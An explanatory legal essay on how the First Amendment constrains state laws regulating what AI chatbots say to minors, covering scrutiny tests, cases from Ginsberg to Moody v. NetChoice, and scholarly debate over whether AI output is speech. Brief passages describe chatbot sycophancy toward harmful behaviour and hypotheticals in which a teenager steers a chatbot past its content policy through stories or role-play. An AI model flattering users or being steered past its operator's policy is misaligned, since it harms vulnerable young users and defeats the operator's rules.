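# Constitutional limits on regulating what AI models say to young users

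## The tests courts apply to speech laws, and how a chatbot comes to say what it says

An AI chatbot responds to a person's words with text, voice or images, known as its output. American states have begun to regulate what that output may contain when the person is a child. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in *SB 1119* (2026) that a 2025 state law covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Every three hours, their operators, the people or companies that make them available, must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human. Operators must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. In September 2026 California added a longer statute, Adam's Law, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

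Laws regulating what chatbots say to young users must comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and applies to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. The amendment restrains only governments, so a company can train its chatbot never to mention politics without violating anyone's First Amendment rights, but a state that orders the company to do so has to justify the order.

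Court judgments count as government action too. The Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to damages awarded under state law for speech since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. A legislature therefore can't avoid the Constitution by leaving enforcement to parents' lawsuits. Lawsuits do have one advantage for the state over flat bans. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court noted that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury and trace it to a breach of duty, and that these requirements may leave speakers some breathing room.

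### The order of the questions

Courts work through a challenge to a speech law in a fairly settled order. Suppose, for example, that state legislators worried about eating disorders pass a law barring chatbots from discussing dieting with minors.

A court first asks whether the law regulates speech. States often argue that they are regulating conduct, and *Chiles* is now the leading case against that argument. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from "conversion therapy" with minors, meaning any attempt to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor, sued. Colorado called her work a treatment, but eight of the nine justices held that the label made no difference because she only talks with her clients.

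Two kinds of law that affect speech count as conduct rules. One restricts words because they are part of a separate crime, such as an offer to sell contraband. The other restricts an act for reasons unrelated to any message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires may stop someone from burning a flag in protest, but it applies equally to burning leaves.

The dieting rule fits neither description, because it is triggered by a discussion. The state could reword it as a rule about product features. Arkansas tried something close to that with Act 901 of 2025, which barred social media platforms from using any "design, algorithm, or feature" that they knew, or should have known, causes a user to develop an eating disorder. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas blocked the provision in *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025) at the request of NetChoice, a trade association for internet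 companies. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* quotes the judge's finding that the Act's provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech." Courts have only begun to address the harder question of whether a machine's output is anybody's speech. The steps below assume that it is, or at least that the minor has a right to receive it.

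Next comes the question of whether the speech belongs to a category that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. The list is short and old:

- obscenity, which the Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), describes as patently offensive portrayals of sexual conduct that, taken as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value;
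- child sexual abuse material;
- incitement, meaning speech that aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it;
- speech integral to a crime;
- fraud, defamation and "fighting words".

Courts do not create a new category of unprotected speech just because speech causes harm. The Arkansas judge accepted that unrestricted social media can hurt children but called the scale of the harm "largely beside the point", because the Supreme Court has refused to strip speech of protection by weighing its harms against its benefits. In *Chiles* the justices likewise declined to create a new category for "substandard care". Obscenity is the only category in which the Supreme Court has let legislatures draw a different line for minors, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the Harvard Law Review's *Constitutional Law Leading Case* reads the law the same way. In *Brown v. Entertainment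 Merchants Association* (2011) the Court declined to extend that treatment to violent video games. Talk about dieting, including bad advice, does not fall into any unprotected category.

The court then classifies the law by what triggers it. A content-based law applies because of the subject or message of the speech. A viewpoint-based law goes further and restricts only one side of an issue. A neutral law, such as a one-hour limit on every conversation, applies regardless of subject or message.

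A minor exemption can determine whether a court treats a law as content-based. Nebraska passed a law requiring age checks and parental consent before a minor could open a social media account, but exempted sites that mainly offer career development. In *NetChoice v. Hilgers* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska held that this exemption alone made the law content-based, because a platform could escape every duty by changing its subject to careers.

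The dieting rule is plainly content-based, but it is not viewpoint-based, because it stops a chatbot from warning against crash diets as well as from recommending them. A rule that no chatbot may *encourage* a minor to diet would be narrower and much more sensible. However, it would probably be viewpoint-based under *Chiles*, since a chatbot could talk a child out of a diet but not into one. Drafters of child-safety rules often face this problem, because a rule that protects children from bad advice generally has to take a position on which advice is bad.

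### The tests

The test a court applies depends on how it classifies the law. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the three levels of scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornographic websites. The rule for viewpoint discrimination comes from *Chiles*.

| What the law does | Test | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts only unprotected speech, or ordinary conduct | Rational basis | The challenger must show that no conceivable legitimate reason supports the law |
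| Restricts speech without regard to its content, or burdens protected speech only incidentally | Intermediate scrutiny | The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden not substantially greater than necessary |
| Restricts protected speech because of its subject or message | Strict scrutiny | The government must show a compelling interest and no less restrictive way of serving it |
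| Restricts one side of a subject | Strict scrutiny at least | The government must show the same, and almost never succeeds |

The difference between intermediate and strict scrutiny decides most cases. Intermediate scrutiny lets a state choose a reasonable method even if a less restrictive one would work as well, but a law fails strict scrutiny if a less restrictive method would work.

The Nebraska ruling went against the state even though the judge accepted that empirical data supported its claim of a mental health crisis. The state's expert linked rising social media use to depression, self-harm, suicide and eating disorders among adolescents, but traced the damage largely to personalised feeds and particular kinds of content. The law covered practically any site whose account holders could post to one another, including sites without such feeds, so it did not fit the harm. The judge added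 that it would fail intermediate scrutiny for much the same reason.

The dieting rule would probably fail strict scrutiny. Preventing eating disorders in children would very likely count as a compelling interest, but the state would need evidence that chatbots' talk of dieting contributes to those disorders, not just that the disorders exist. Tailoring is a bigger problem. The rule would stop a chatbot from answering a diabetic fifteen-year-old's question about carbohydrates, helping a pupil with health-class homework, or telling a girl whether skipping meals is dangerous. Yet the same children could still find the same diets in videos and magazines. A ban confined to instructions for dangerous food restriction would burden far less speech, and so might parental controls.

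The state's lawyers would have one argument left. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result in *Chiles* but wrote separately that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would pose "a different and more difficult question". She noted that the Court has often applied less strict scrutiny where there is no real concern that officials are suppressing ideas, and that rules about what doctors and counsellors say may be such a case. The dieting rule is viewpoint-neutral and concerns health, so the state could argue that it deserves the same treatment. But a chatbot is not a licensed professional treating a patient, and Kagan left the question open even for professionals.

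### How a challenge reaches a judge

A company can challenge a law as a whole, which is a facial challenge, or challenge one use of it, which is an as-applied challenge. Chiles brought an as-applied challenge and conceded that Colorado could ban physical techniques such as electric shocks. A facial challenge is harder to win. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over how platforms moderate posts, the judge must first work out everything the law covers and then compare its lawful applications with its unlawful ones. The challenger wins only if the unlawful applications substantially outweigh the lawful ones.

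That comparison is short for the dieting rule because nearly every application restricts protected speech. It is much longer for a statute with twenty different duties, and challengers often target single provisions instead, as NetChoice did in Nebraska. The judge blocked the age checks and the consent requirement but left in force a duty to let parents see a child's posts and messages. He relied on the law's severability clause, which keeps the valid parts of a statute in force when other parts are held invalid.

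Many of the rulings on these laws are preliminary injunctions, orders that stop enforcement while a case goes on. A judge weighs the challenger's chance of winning, the risk of irreparable harm to the challenger, the balance of harms between the two sides, and the public interest. In speech cases the chance of winning usually decides the outcome, but not always. In 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, asked a federal judge to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. The judge refused without reaching the merits and faulted the company for suing only shortly before the ban took effect, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), a commentary sharply critical of the decision. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found the balance of harms to weigh "heavily in favor of the state". The refusal is not evidence either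 way on whether the ban is constitutional.

A granted injunction is also provisional. The Nebraska judge repeatedly tied his conclusions to the early stage of the case, and fuller evidence could change them. A final judgment carries more weight. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas entered one in *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2025) against Act 689, an earlier Arkansas law on age checks for social media.

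Companies cannot get early review of some provisions. Act 901 let parents sue a platform after a child's suicide or attempted suicide, and the Arkansas judge held that he could not block that part because no state official enforced it, so he had nobody to restrain. A company may therefore be unable to raise the First Amendment against such a provision until a parent sues.

The judge struck down Act 689 for vagueness as well as on free speech grounds. A law is void for vagueness when ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or when it leaves officials free to decide that for themselves. Such a law violates the right to due process, so courts treat vagueness as a separate claim. Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge* reports that the judge found the Act too unclear about which services it covered and used Snapchat as a prime example. In April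 2026 a later Arkansas law ran into the same problem over a ban on practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, as Axios reported in *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026). The dieting rule could also be challenged as vague. It is unclear whether a recipe for lentil soup would count as discussing dieting, or an answer about fasting during Ramadan or making weight for a wrestling team.

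If the state replaced the ban with a rule that every chatbot must tell minors that dieting can lead to an eating disorder, the required notice would be compelled speech. Courts ordinarily treat compelled speech as content-based because the government dictates the message. They apply a more lenient test to required disclosures of factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech. The notice "You are talking to a machine" looks like a good candidate for that test. Health warnings are legally riskier. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).

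Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a federal statute that shields online services from much liability for what other people post. It is a separate defence from the First Amendment.

### Where people shape the output

Everything so far would apply to a magazine's diet column, which a writer wrote and an editor approved. Nobody writes a chatbot's reply in that way, but people influence it at several points. Later arguments about whose speech the reply is, and who is responsible for it, depend on which of those points a judge considers.

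To build a chatbot, developers gather an enormous quantity of text and break it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They give a neural network, a web of adjustable connections, an incomplete sequence of tokens and have it predict the next one. When the prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the connections slightly, and it repeats this until the predictions are good. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites reports that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, learned from roughly 10 trillion words, mostly from the public internet. Developers choose the training text but not the sentences the model later produces, and a collection that large will include crash-diet forums as well as paediatric guidelines.

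The model then goes through feedback training, in which people or other AI models rate or compare sample replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This stage shapes much of a chatbot's manner and causes some of its faults. The committee traces sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, to this use of human feedback. It cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than human respondents did. This tendency matters when, for example, a child seeks approval for skipping dinner.

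Developers also write behaviour policies, documents that describe how a model should act, and use them to guide training. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A sentence about eating disorders in such a document records a human decision about content. These documents are the part of the process most like an editor's style guide.

The operator, often a different company from the developer, can then add a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation and normally hidden from the user. The operator might use it to tell the model to act as a cheerful maths tutor and avoid medical questions. Filters are separate programs that scan what the user types or what the model produces, and block or replace anything that matches a forbidden pattern.

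The last input is the user's prompt, along with the rest of the conversation and anything the service has stored from earlier ones. Users steer output a great deal. A teenager who is refused a diet plan may ask for a short story about a dancer who follows one, and get the plan that way.

The model uses all this to build its reply one token at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can draw different answers. No employee reads the answer before the child does. An operator told to obey the dieting rule could therefore make forbidden replies rarer but could hardly promise to prevent them all. It could rewrite the policy and retrain the model, which might preserve the useful answer to the diabetic fifteen-year-old but would let some forbidden replies through. Or it could install a filter that stops every conversation containing the word "calories". A heavier penalty for a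 single forbidden reply gives the operator more reason to choose the filter, which would block more lawful speech.

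## What a state may keep from minors, 1968 to 2011

The special rule for minors and sexual material comes from the prosecution of Sam Ginsberg, who ran a stationery shop and lunch counter on Long Island. In October 1965 he twice sold a 16-year-old boy a pair of "girlie" magazines. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the boy's mother had told him to buy them so that New York could prosecute Ginsberg. Adults could lawfully buy the same magazines, but New York made it a crime to knowingly sell anyone under 17 a picture of nudity that was "harmful to minors".

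The legislature defined "harmful to minors" by applying each part of the adult obscenity test to minors. A picture was harmful if it appealed mainly to minors' prurient, shameful or morbid interest, offended adult standards of what is suitable for minors, and had no redeeming social importance for them.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). Justice William Brennan found two interests behind the law. Parents have the primary claim to raise their children and may have the law's help in doing so, and the state has its own interest in children's welfare. Parents who disagreed with the legislature could still buy the magazines for their children.

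Brennan asked for very little proof of harm because obscenity is unprotected speech. The law could stand as long as the legislators' belief that the pictures harmed minors was "not irrational". The legislators had declared such material a basic factor in impairing young people's moral development, and Brennan thought it "very doubtful" that this was an accepted scientific fact. But researchers had neither demonstrated nor disproved a causal link, and he resolved that uncertainty in the state's favor.

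Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result for a different reason. He wrote that First Amendment guarantees depend on people being able to choose for themselves what to read, and that a state may decide that a child lacks that ability "in some precisely delineated areas".

Jacksonville, Florida, tried to go further than New York by banning drive-in cinemas from showing bare breasts, buttocks or pubic areas on any screen visible from a public place. In 1972 it charged Richard Erznoznik, a cinema manager, over an R-rated film called *Class of '74*. The city argued, among other defences, that the ban protected children, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975). Justice Lewis Powell pointed out that the ban covered a baby's buttocks, the body of a war victim and bathers on a beach, none of which is obscene even for a child. He set out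 the general rule that a government may not suppress otherwise protected speech "solely to protect the young from ideas or images" that legislators consider unsuitable.

Powell's opinion offers support to both sides in later cases. He accepted as settled law that states may control what reaches minors more strictly than what reaches adults, but he also wrote that minors have "a significant measure" of First Amendment protection. A footnote adds that age is a significant factor in judging whether a minor is capable of making his or her own choices. On that reasoning, a rule for eight-year-olds would be easier to defend than the same rule for seventeen-year-olds.

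### Rules for children that also reach adults

Unlike Ginsberg, who could see the customers at his counter, people who published on the early internet could not see their readers, a problem Congress ran into twice.

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly transmit "indecent" messages to minors online, or to display "patently offensive" ones to them. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that both rules violated the First Amendment. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the ruling gave online speech the same strong protection as print, rather than the weaker protection broadcasters get.

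The main difficulty was the effect on adults. LexPlug's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, a case summary, explains that requiring a credit card or adult ID would have shut out many adults and cost non-commercial speakers too much. A cautious speaker would therefore have had to stop speaking to everyone. Parents were also starting to get software to control what their children saw. The Court held that a law may not suppress a large amount of speech among adults if a less restrictive method would protect children at least as well.

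Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, would have struck down less of the Act. In her separate opinion, which the O'Connor Institute reproduces, she compared such laws to zoning and considered them valid only if adults could still obtain the speech. Under her approach, a state's law could be upheld once age checks improve, and in 2025 the Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

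Congress drafted its second attempt, the Child Online Protection Act, much more carefully. The Act applied only to commercial publishers on the web and borrowed the "harmful to minors" idea from *Ginsberg*. Violators faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison, but publishers had a defence if they checked ages by credit card or another reasonable method. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court still voted 5–4 to keep the law on hold.

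Under Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion, a judge must ask whether the law is the least restrictive of the effective methods available, and the government must prove that the alternatives would work less well. It is not enough that the law adds some protection to what already exists, because almost any restriction on speech would do that.

Here the alternative was filtering software on the family computer. An adult without children never encounters the filter, and a parent can switch it off. Filters can also block foreign pornography, which the Act did not stop, and they work on email. Kennedy admitted that they block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones. But the government had not shown that they were less effective than the Act, which a child with a credit card could get around. Congress might be unable to require filters, but Kennedy did not consider this a serious objection because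 it could encourage schools, libraries and parents to use them.

The decision upheld only a preliminary injunction. The trial judge's findings about the technology were five years old, so the Court sent the case back for a trial with newer evidence.

### The ban on violent video games

All of these laws concerned sex or nudity. In 2005 California tried to apply the *Ginsberg* approach to violence. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this attempt in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gives the fullest account of what a state must prove before it restricts speech to children.

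The California law prohibited shops from selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. It covered only games that let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being. The game also had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", violate community standards of what is suitable for minors, and lack serious value for them. A parent, grandparent, aunt, uncle or guardian could still give the child the game. Video game trade associations sued before the state could enforce the law.

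Seven justices voted against the law. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the majority opinion, which four others joined. California conceded that video games are speech, and Scalia agreed because games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot, music and the player's interaction with the virtual world.

California had copied the wording of obscenity law, but Scalia held that obscenity covers only sexual conduct. In his reading, New York had adjusted the boundary of an already unprotected category of speech for a younger audience, while California wanted to create a new category, unprotected only when the audience is children. For that, California needed to show a long American tradition of keeping violent stories from children. Scalia found none, and he pointed to Grimm's fairy tales, in which doves peck out the eyes of Cinderella's stepsisters and Hansel and Gretel kill their captor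 in an oven. Adults had blamed dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books in turn for corrupting the young, and Scalia saw video games as the latest target.

The state replied that games are different because the player takes part in the violence and decides how it ends. Scalia answered that children had been choosing the endings of choose-your-own-adventure books since at least 1969. He considered taking part in the violence only a difference of degree, because all good literature draws readers in and makes them identify with the characters.

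### The evidence California offered

The law therefore faced strict scrutiny. Scalia required the state to identify an "actual problem" and to show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that legislators could reasonably predict harm from competing studies, as the Court had allowed Congress to do in a case about cable television. But that case involved a content-neutral law and intermediate scrutiny. Uncertainty about harm had helped the state in *Ginsberg*, but under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, Scalia wrote, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

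California relied mostly on the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. Scalia had several objections to their research:

- Nearly all of it showed correlation, and most of the studies had admitted flaws in their methods.
- The effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Others made louder noises for a few minutes.
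- Other media had similar effects. Anderson had testified that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of violence on television, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, and even from a picture of a gun.

The last objection is the hardest for a state to overcome, because it would remain even if better studies proved causation. If cartoons do the same harm, the state has to explain why it regulates only games. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" for that reason, and thought this was enough to defeat it. Such a gap suggests that legislators may simply dislike a particular speaker or message. The exemption for relatives further weakened the state's case. It let an aunt approve the games without any check that she was the child's aunt, which a state that really considered them dangerous would be unlikely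 to allow.

California also defended the law as a way to help parents, but it was too broad for that purpose because it also restricted children whose parents didn't mind violent games. Parents who objected could already use the industry's age ratings, which most shops enforced. About 20% of under-17s could still buy games rated M, for mature players, but Scalia held that a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of improvement.

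### The justices who disagreed

Four justices did not join Scalia's opinion, and states defending newer child-safety laws now rely on what they wrote.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have struck down the law only because it was vague. He argued that Americans had some shared sense of which sexual material was unfit for children, but not of which violence was "deviant" or "morbid". The law also treated small children and 17-year-olds alike. He would have left open whether a better-drafted law could survive.

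Alito's larger complaint was that the majority had assumed too quickly that a new technology was like an old one. He wanted judges to go slowly and accept that legislators might understand the technology's effects better than they did. He compared reading about the axe murder in *Crime and Punishment* with playing it in a game of the near future, where the player might give the killer his own face, decide whether to strike, swing the axe with his own arms and feel the blood. Even the game developers' association, which opposed the law, had told the Court that games were "far more concretely interactive" than books. Scalia replied that the studies before the Court were about this technology and still did not prove the harm. He added that if Alito was unsure whether games were different, the state had not met its burden.

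Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on historical grounds. He concluded from colonial laws, child-rearing manuals and Thomas Jefferson's letters to his daughter that the founding generation gave parents complete authority over their children, and so could not have understood "the freedom of speech" to include a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. On his reading, a law requiring parental consent would raise no First Amendment problem in most cases. No other justice joined him. Scalia objected that this theory would let a state make it a crime to admit a teenager to a political rally or a church without a parent's written permission. He wrote that such a law imposes the government's authority and gives parents only a veto.

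Justice Stephen Breyer also dissented, but he applied strict scrutiny and thought the law passed. He asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the benefit, and considered it modest because any child with a willing parent could still get the game. He read *Ginsberg* as a case about protecting children, since the magazines were not obscene for adults. He found it odd that, under the majority's reading, a state could stop a 13-year-old boy from buying a picture of a nude woman but, unless the game also showed the woman topless, could not stop him from buying one in which he tortures and kills her.

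Breyer cited experiments that randomly assigned people to violent or non-violent games, and studies that followed young people over time. These answer part of Scalia's complaint about correlation, but not his point about cartoons. The two justices differed mainly over which side should lose when experts disagree. Breyer admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right, but he would have deferred to the legislature because several associations of doctors and psychologists had reviewed the research and found a significant risk. Scalia treated the same admission as proof that California had failed.

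### What states could do in 2011

After *Brown*, a state could still forbid shops to sell minors material that was obscene for their age, as long as adults could get it. It could also promote filters and ratings, and perhaps enforce decisions that parents had already made. Scalia gave the example of a law requiring concert promoters to turn away children whose parents had forbidden them to attend.

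A state could not ban the sale of a gory novel to a 15-year-old, require a parent's consent before a teenager heard a political speech, or restrict adults' reading to what was fit for children. A new law against violent games would have needed evidence that they cause real harm and that other media do not cause the same harm, a strict requirement that five justices supported. Scalia did not say such evidence was impossible to find, but Alito suspected it might be, given the nature of the subject. The law would also have needed clearer definitions to satisfy Alito and Roberts.

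## Is machine output speech? Moody v. NetChoice and the scholars, 2022 to 2026

California conceded in *Brown* that video games are speech, which was hard to dispute because people had written the dialogue and designed the characters. But nobody writes a chatbot's replies in advance. If the First Amendment doesn't cover those replies at all, the tests that California's ban failed don't apply, and a state can regulate what a chatbot tells a child about as freely as it regulates toys.

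Suppose a company trains its chatbot to follow a written policy against romantic role-play. A 16-year-old asks the chatbot to be his girlfriend, and it declines. He then suggests that they write a play together and gives it the part of someone in love with his character. Twenty messages later, it is writing a tender but nonsexual scene that the policy forbids. The company wanted the refusal but not the scene, and a legal theory that protects one may not protect the other.

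### What *Moody* decided about feeds

The Supreme Court came closest to addressing the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. After platforms shut down President Trump's accounts following the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting the platforms' power to remove or demote posts. NetChoice and another trade association sued.

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a feed as a compilation, like the contents of a newspaper or the line-up of a parade. Choosing which of other people's posts to include, and in what order, is itself expressive. A state may not override those choices merely because it "would prefer a different mix of messages". Software does most of the sorting, but Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds reflect the platforms' written standards about which kinds of speech they don't want to promote.

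In a footnote, Kagan left open whether the First Amendment protects "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", which give people whatever they appear to want and follow no content standards. The litigation over California's law on personalised feeds has since raised that question.

In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) draws on the footnote to argue that chatbots may deserve weaker protection because they mainly respond to what users type. The footnote doesn't fit the chatbot in the example, because the company's written policy on romance is a content standard. A typed request also differs from a record of clicks, since the user is deliberately asking for something.

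Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about AI. She reasoned that if people decide to exclude posts that support some position and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about owners who ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a large language model to decide which posts are hateful, because it might be unclear that any human had made an expressive choice. The role-play policy resembles her second case, since the company wrote the rule and left the model to judge what counts as romance. But Barrett was only raising a doubt, and no other justice joined her opinion.

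The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was valid. Both sides had focused on applications such as Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and the lower courts had not determined what else the laws covered. A facial challenge requires courts to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, which they could not do without that information. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that lower courts might need more facts to decide the challenges fairly. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, stressed how incomplete the record was and asked whether decisions by AI algorithms are as expressive as decisions by people.

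The rule on facial challenges will matter for chatbot statutes because they tend to cover very different products. A company that challenges such a statute as a whole may have to show how the statute applies to both a companion app with no content policy and a closely supervised homework tutor.

### The Florida case returns

The Florida case went back to Judge Robert Hinkle, who had first blocked the law in 2021. By June 2026 the two sides had completed discovery, in which they must exchange evidence, so he had a much fuller record than the Supreme Court had. Masnick (2026), a critic of the law who writes for Techdirt, quotes Hinkle's ruling at length.

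Florida argued that platforms show people whatever will keep them on the site longest and that algorithms make these decisions without human involvement. Hinkle was willing to accept the first claim but rejected the second, because people adopt the platforms' standards, build algorithms that incorporate them, and exclude a great deal of material. The evidence left no genuine dispute that standards played a significant role at all six platforms he considered. He also noted that the Supreme Court in *Moody* had protected editorial judgments "influencing" the content of feeds, without requiring that those judgments fully determine it. Hinkle concluded that "the First Amendment applies to mixed curation", meaning feeds that people and algorithms shape together.

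The law still survived for the time being. Hinkle denied both sides' requests for judgment without a trial, although he found some provisions vague and another "literally impossible" to obey. That provision bars platforms from using algorithms to place posts by or about political candidates above or below other posts, but every post in a feed is above or below others. Masnick blames *Moody* for making a trial necessary.

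Hinkle's reasoning would help an AI company, because the role-play policy influences how the chatbot responds to a lonely teenager, even though it doesn't fully determine the response. However, other courts need not follow one trial judge's ruling, and the analogy between a feed and a chatbot is incomplete. Nearly every post in a feed has a human author, so it would still be somebody's speech if the platform stopped selecting posts. The romantic scene, by contrast, would have no obvious author without the company's policy.

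### The makers' choices

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) cautiously argue that the developer is the author of a model's output, or close enough to one. They reason that the First Amendment protects the speech of organisations, which speak through staff, procedures and tools, and that developers shape a model's output by choosing the texts it learns from and the replies that training rewards. On this view, the output is indirectly the company's attempt to give reliable answers, much as a newspaper is its publisher's attempt to report the news.

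The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives an example from a brief it filed jointly with the Center for Democracy and Technology. A company may instruct the people who rate its model's answers to reward those that match the scientific consensus on climate change, or to do the opposite. Either instruction is a decision about what the chatbot should tell people.

Volokh and colleagues admit that the argument may prove too much, because hiring, firing and budgeting also affect what a company says, and presumably the First Amendment doesn't protect all of those. They also acknowledge that people at the company may not have written or even seen the text. They mention the legal scholar Dan Burk, who compares AI output to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, which people can find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. They reply that developers,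 by contrast, design their models to produce content that people understand.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, makes the strongest case against this theory. He accepts that software can carry its maker's message. *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state, conveys its creator's thoughts about evil because the creator worked to keep every part of it on that subject. Chatbot developers instead try to build something that can discuss anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but it is very unlikely that an engineer at OpenAI had a message about rootworms. Feedback training instils general values, which Salib compares to raising a child. A mother may teach her daughter to be kind, but if the daughter then says that she loves Aunt Jennifer, that is not the mother's statement, and the mother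 may not even like Aunt Jennifer.

The comparison with the child works well for rootworms, but less well for subjects on which a company has taken a position. Salib's test also requires a more specific message than the Supreme Court does. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about who could march in a Boston parade, the Court held that speakers keep their protection even if they combine many voices and fail to "isolate an exact message". *Moody* applied similar reasoning to feeds that carry billions of posts. Salib discusses *Moody* only as a pending case, but he does anticipate the comparison with editors. He answers that an editor adopts someone else's words by receiving them, evaluating them and choosing to publish them. Nobody at an AI company evaluates a reply before the user sees it, but Facebook also puts posts into feeds without anyone reading each one first.

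On this theory, the refusal in the example is well protected. The company decided that its product should not act as a teenager's girlfriend, and a law ordering the chatbot to accept such requests would override that decision. The romantic scene is much harder to defend as the company's speech, since the company had forbidden it. The company's best argument would be that it might stop the chatbot from helping with *Romeo and Juliet* to avoid penalties for romantic scenes that slip through. This argument works only if the First Amendment protects that help.

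### The user's right to receive it

Volokh and colleagues rely more on the rights of listeners. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information and ideas, and has applied it where the speaker's own rights were doubtful. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a rule requiring Americans to register before they could receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad, relying on the recipients' rights. Courts have also said that the dead have no constitutional rights, but banning Machiavelli would still violate his readers' rights. If speech matters because of its value to an audience, people can get that value from a machine's text too.

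Users have a separate claim as speakers, because they draft, edit and research with chatbots. Federal appeals courts have held that people may film the police in public, since a recording lets them show others what happened. Volokh and colleagues argue that an AI program, like a camera, is a tool for speech.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects to the claim about listeners on the ground that reading output doesn't make it speech, just as hearing a tree fall in a forest doesn't make the tree a speaker or the crash speech. The logic is correct, but a chatbot's answer about abortion or climate change, unlike the crash, has content that a person could believe, reject or repeat. Developers also built the chatbot to give such answers.

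Salib's objection is more practical. He agrees that people have an interest in receiving AI output, but he argues that courts give listeners much weaker protection when the speaker has no rights. He relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Court accepted that the refusal affected the professors' First Amendment rights, but upheld it because the government had a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court also let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. If those cases set the standard for chatbots, a state would need little more than an honest and legitimate reason to ban romantic role-play.

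Scholars disagree mainly about whether they do. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, reads *Kleindienst* as a case about immigration, where the government has unusually broad power. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court strongly protected a foreign union organiser whom the government wanted to deport for his political activity. Both cases involved immigration, so he thinks they must differ because the organiser was already in the United States and had speech rights of his own. But expelling a resident differs from refusing entry to a visitor, and *Pell* is a prison case, another area in which judges defer heavily to officials. *Lamont* involved ordinary people reading at home, which is closer to using a chatbot. Salib treats it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, although the Court spoke of "the addressee's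 First Amendment rights". Volokh and colleagues have the better precedent here, but *Lamont* predates the modern tests and doesn't settle how strict the review should be.

Salib would also give less protection to AI as a tool. He points out that when someone asks a friend for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, the haiku is the friend's work, not the speech of the person who asked. He accepts that people use chatbots to proofread, brainstorm or make performance art, but he would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict such uses, as courts do with rules on loudspeakers.

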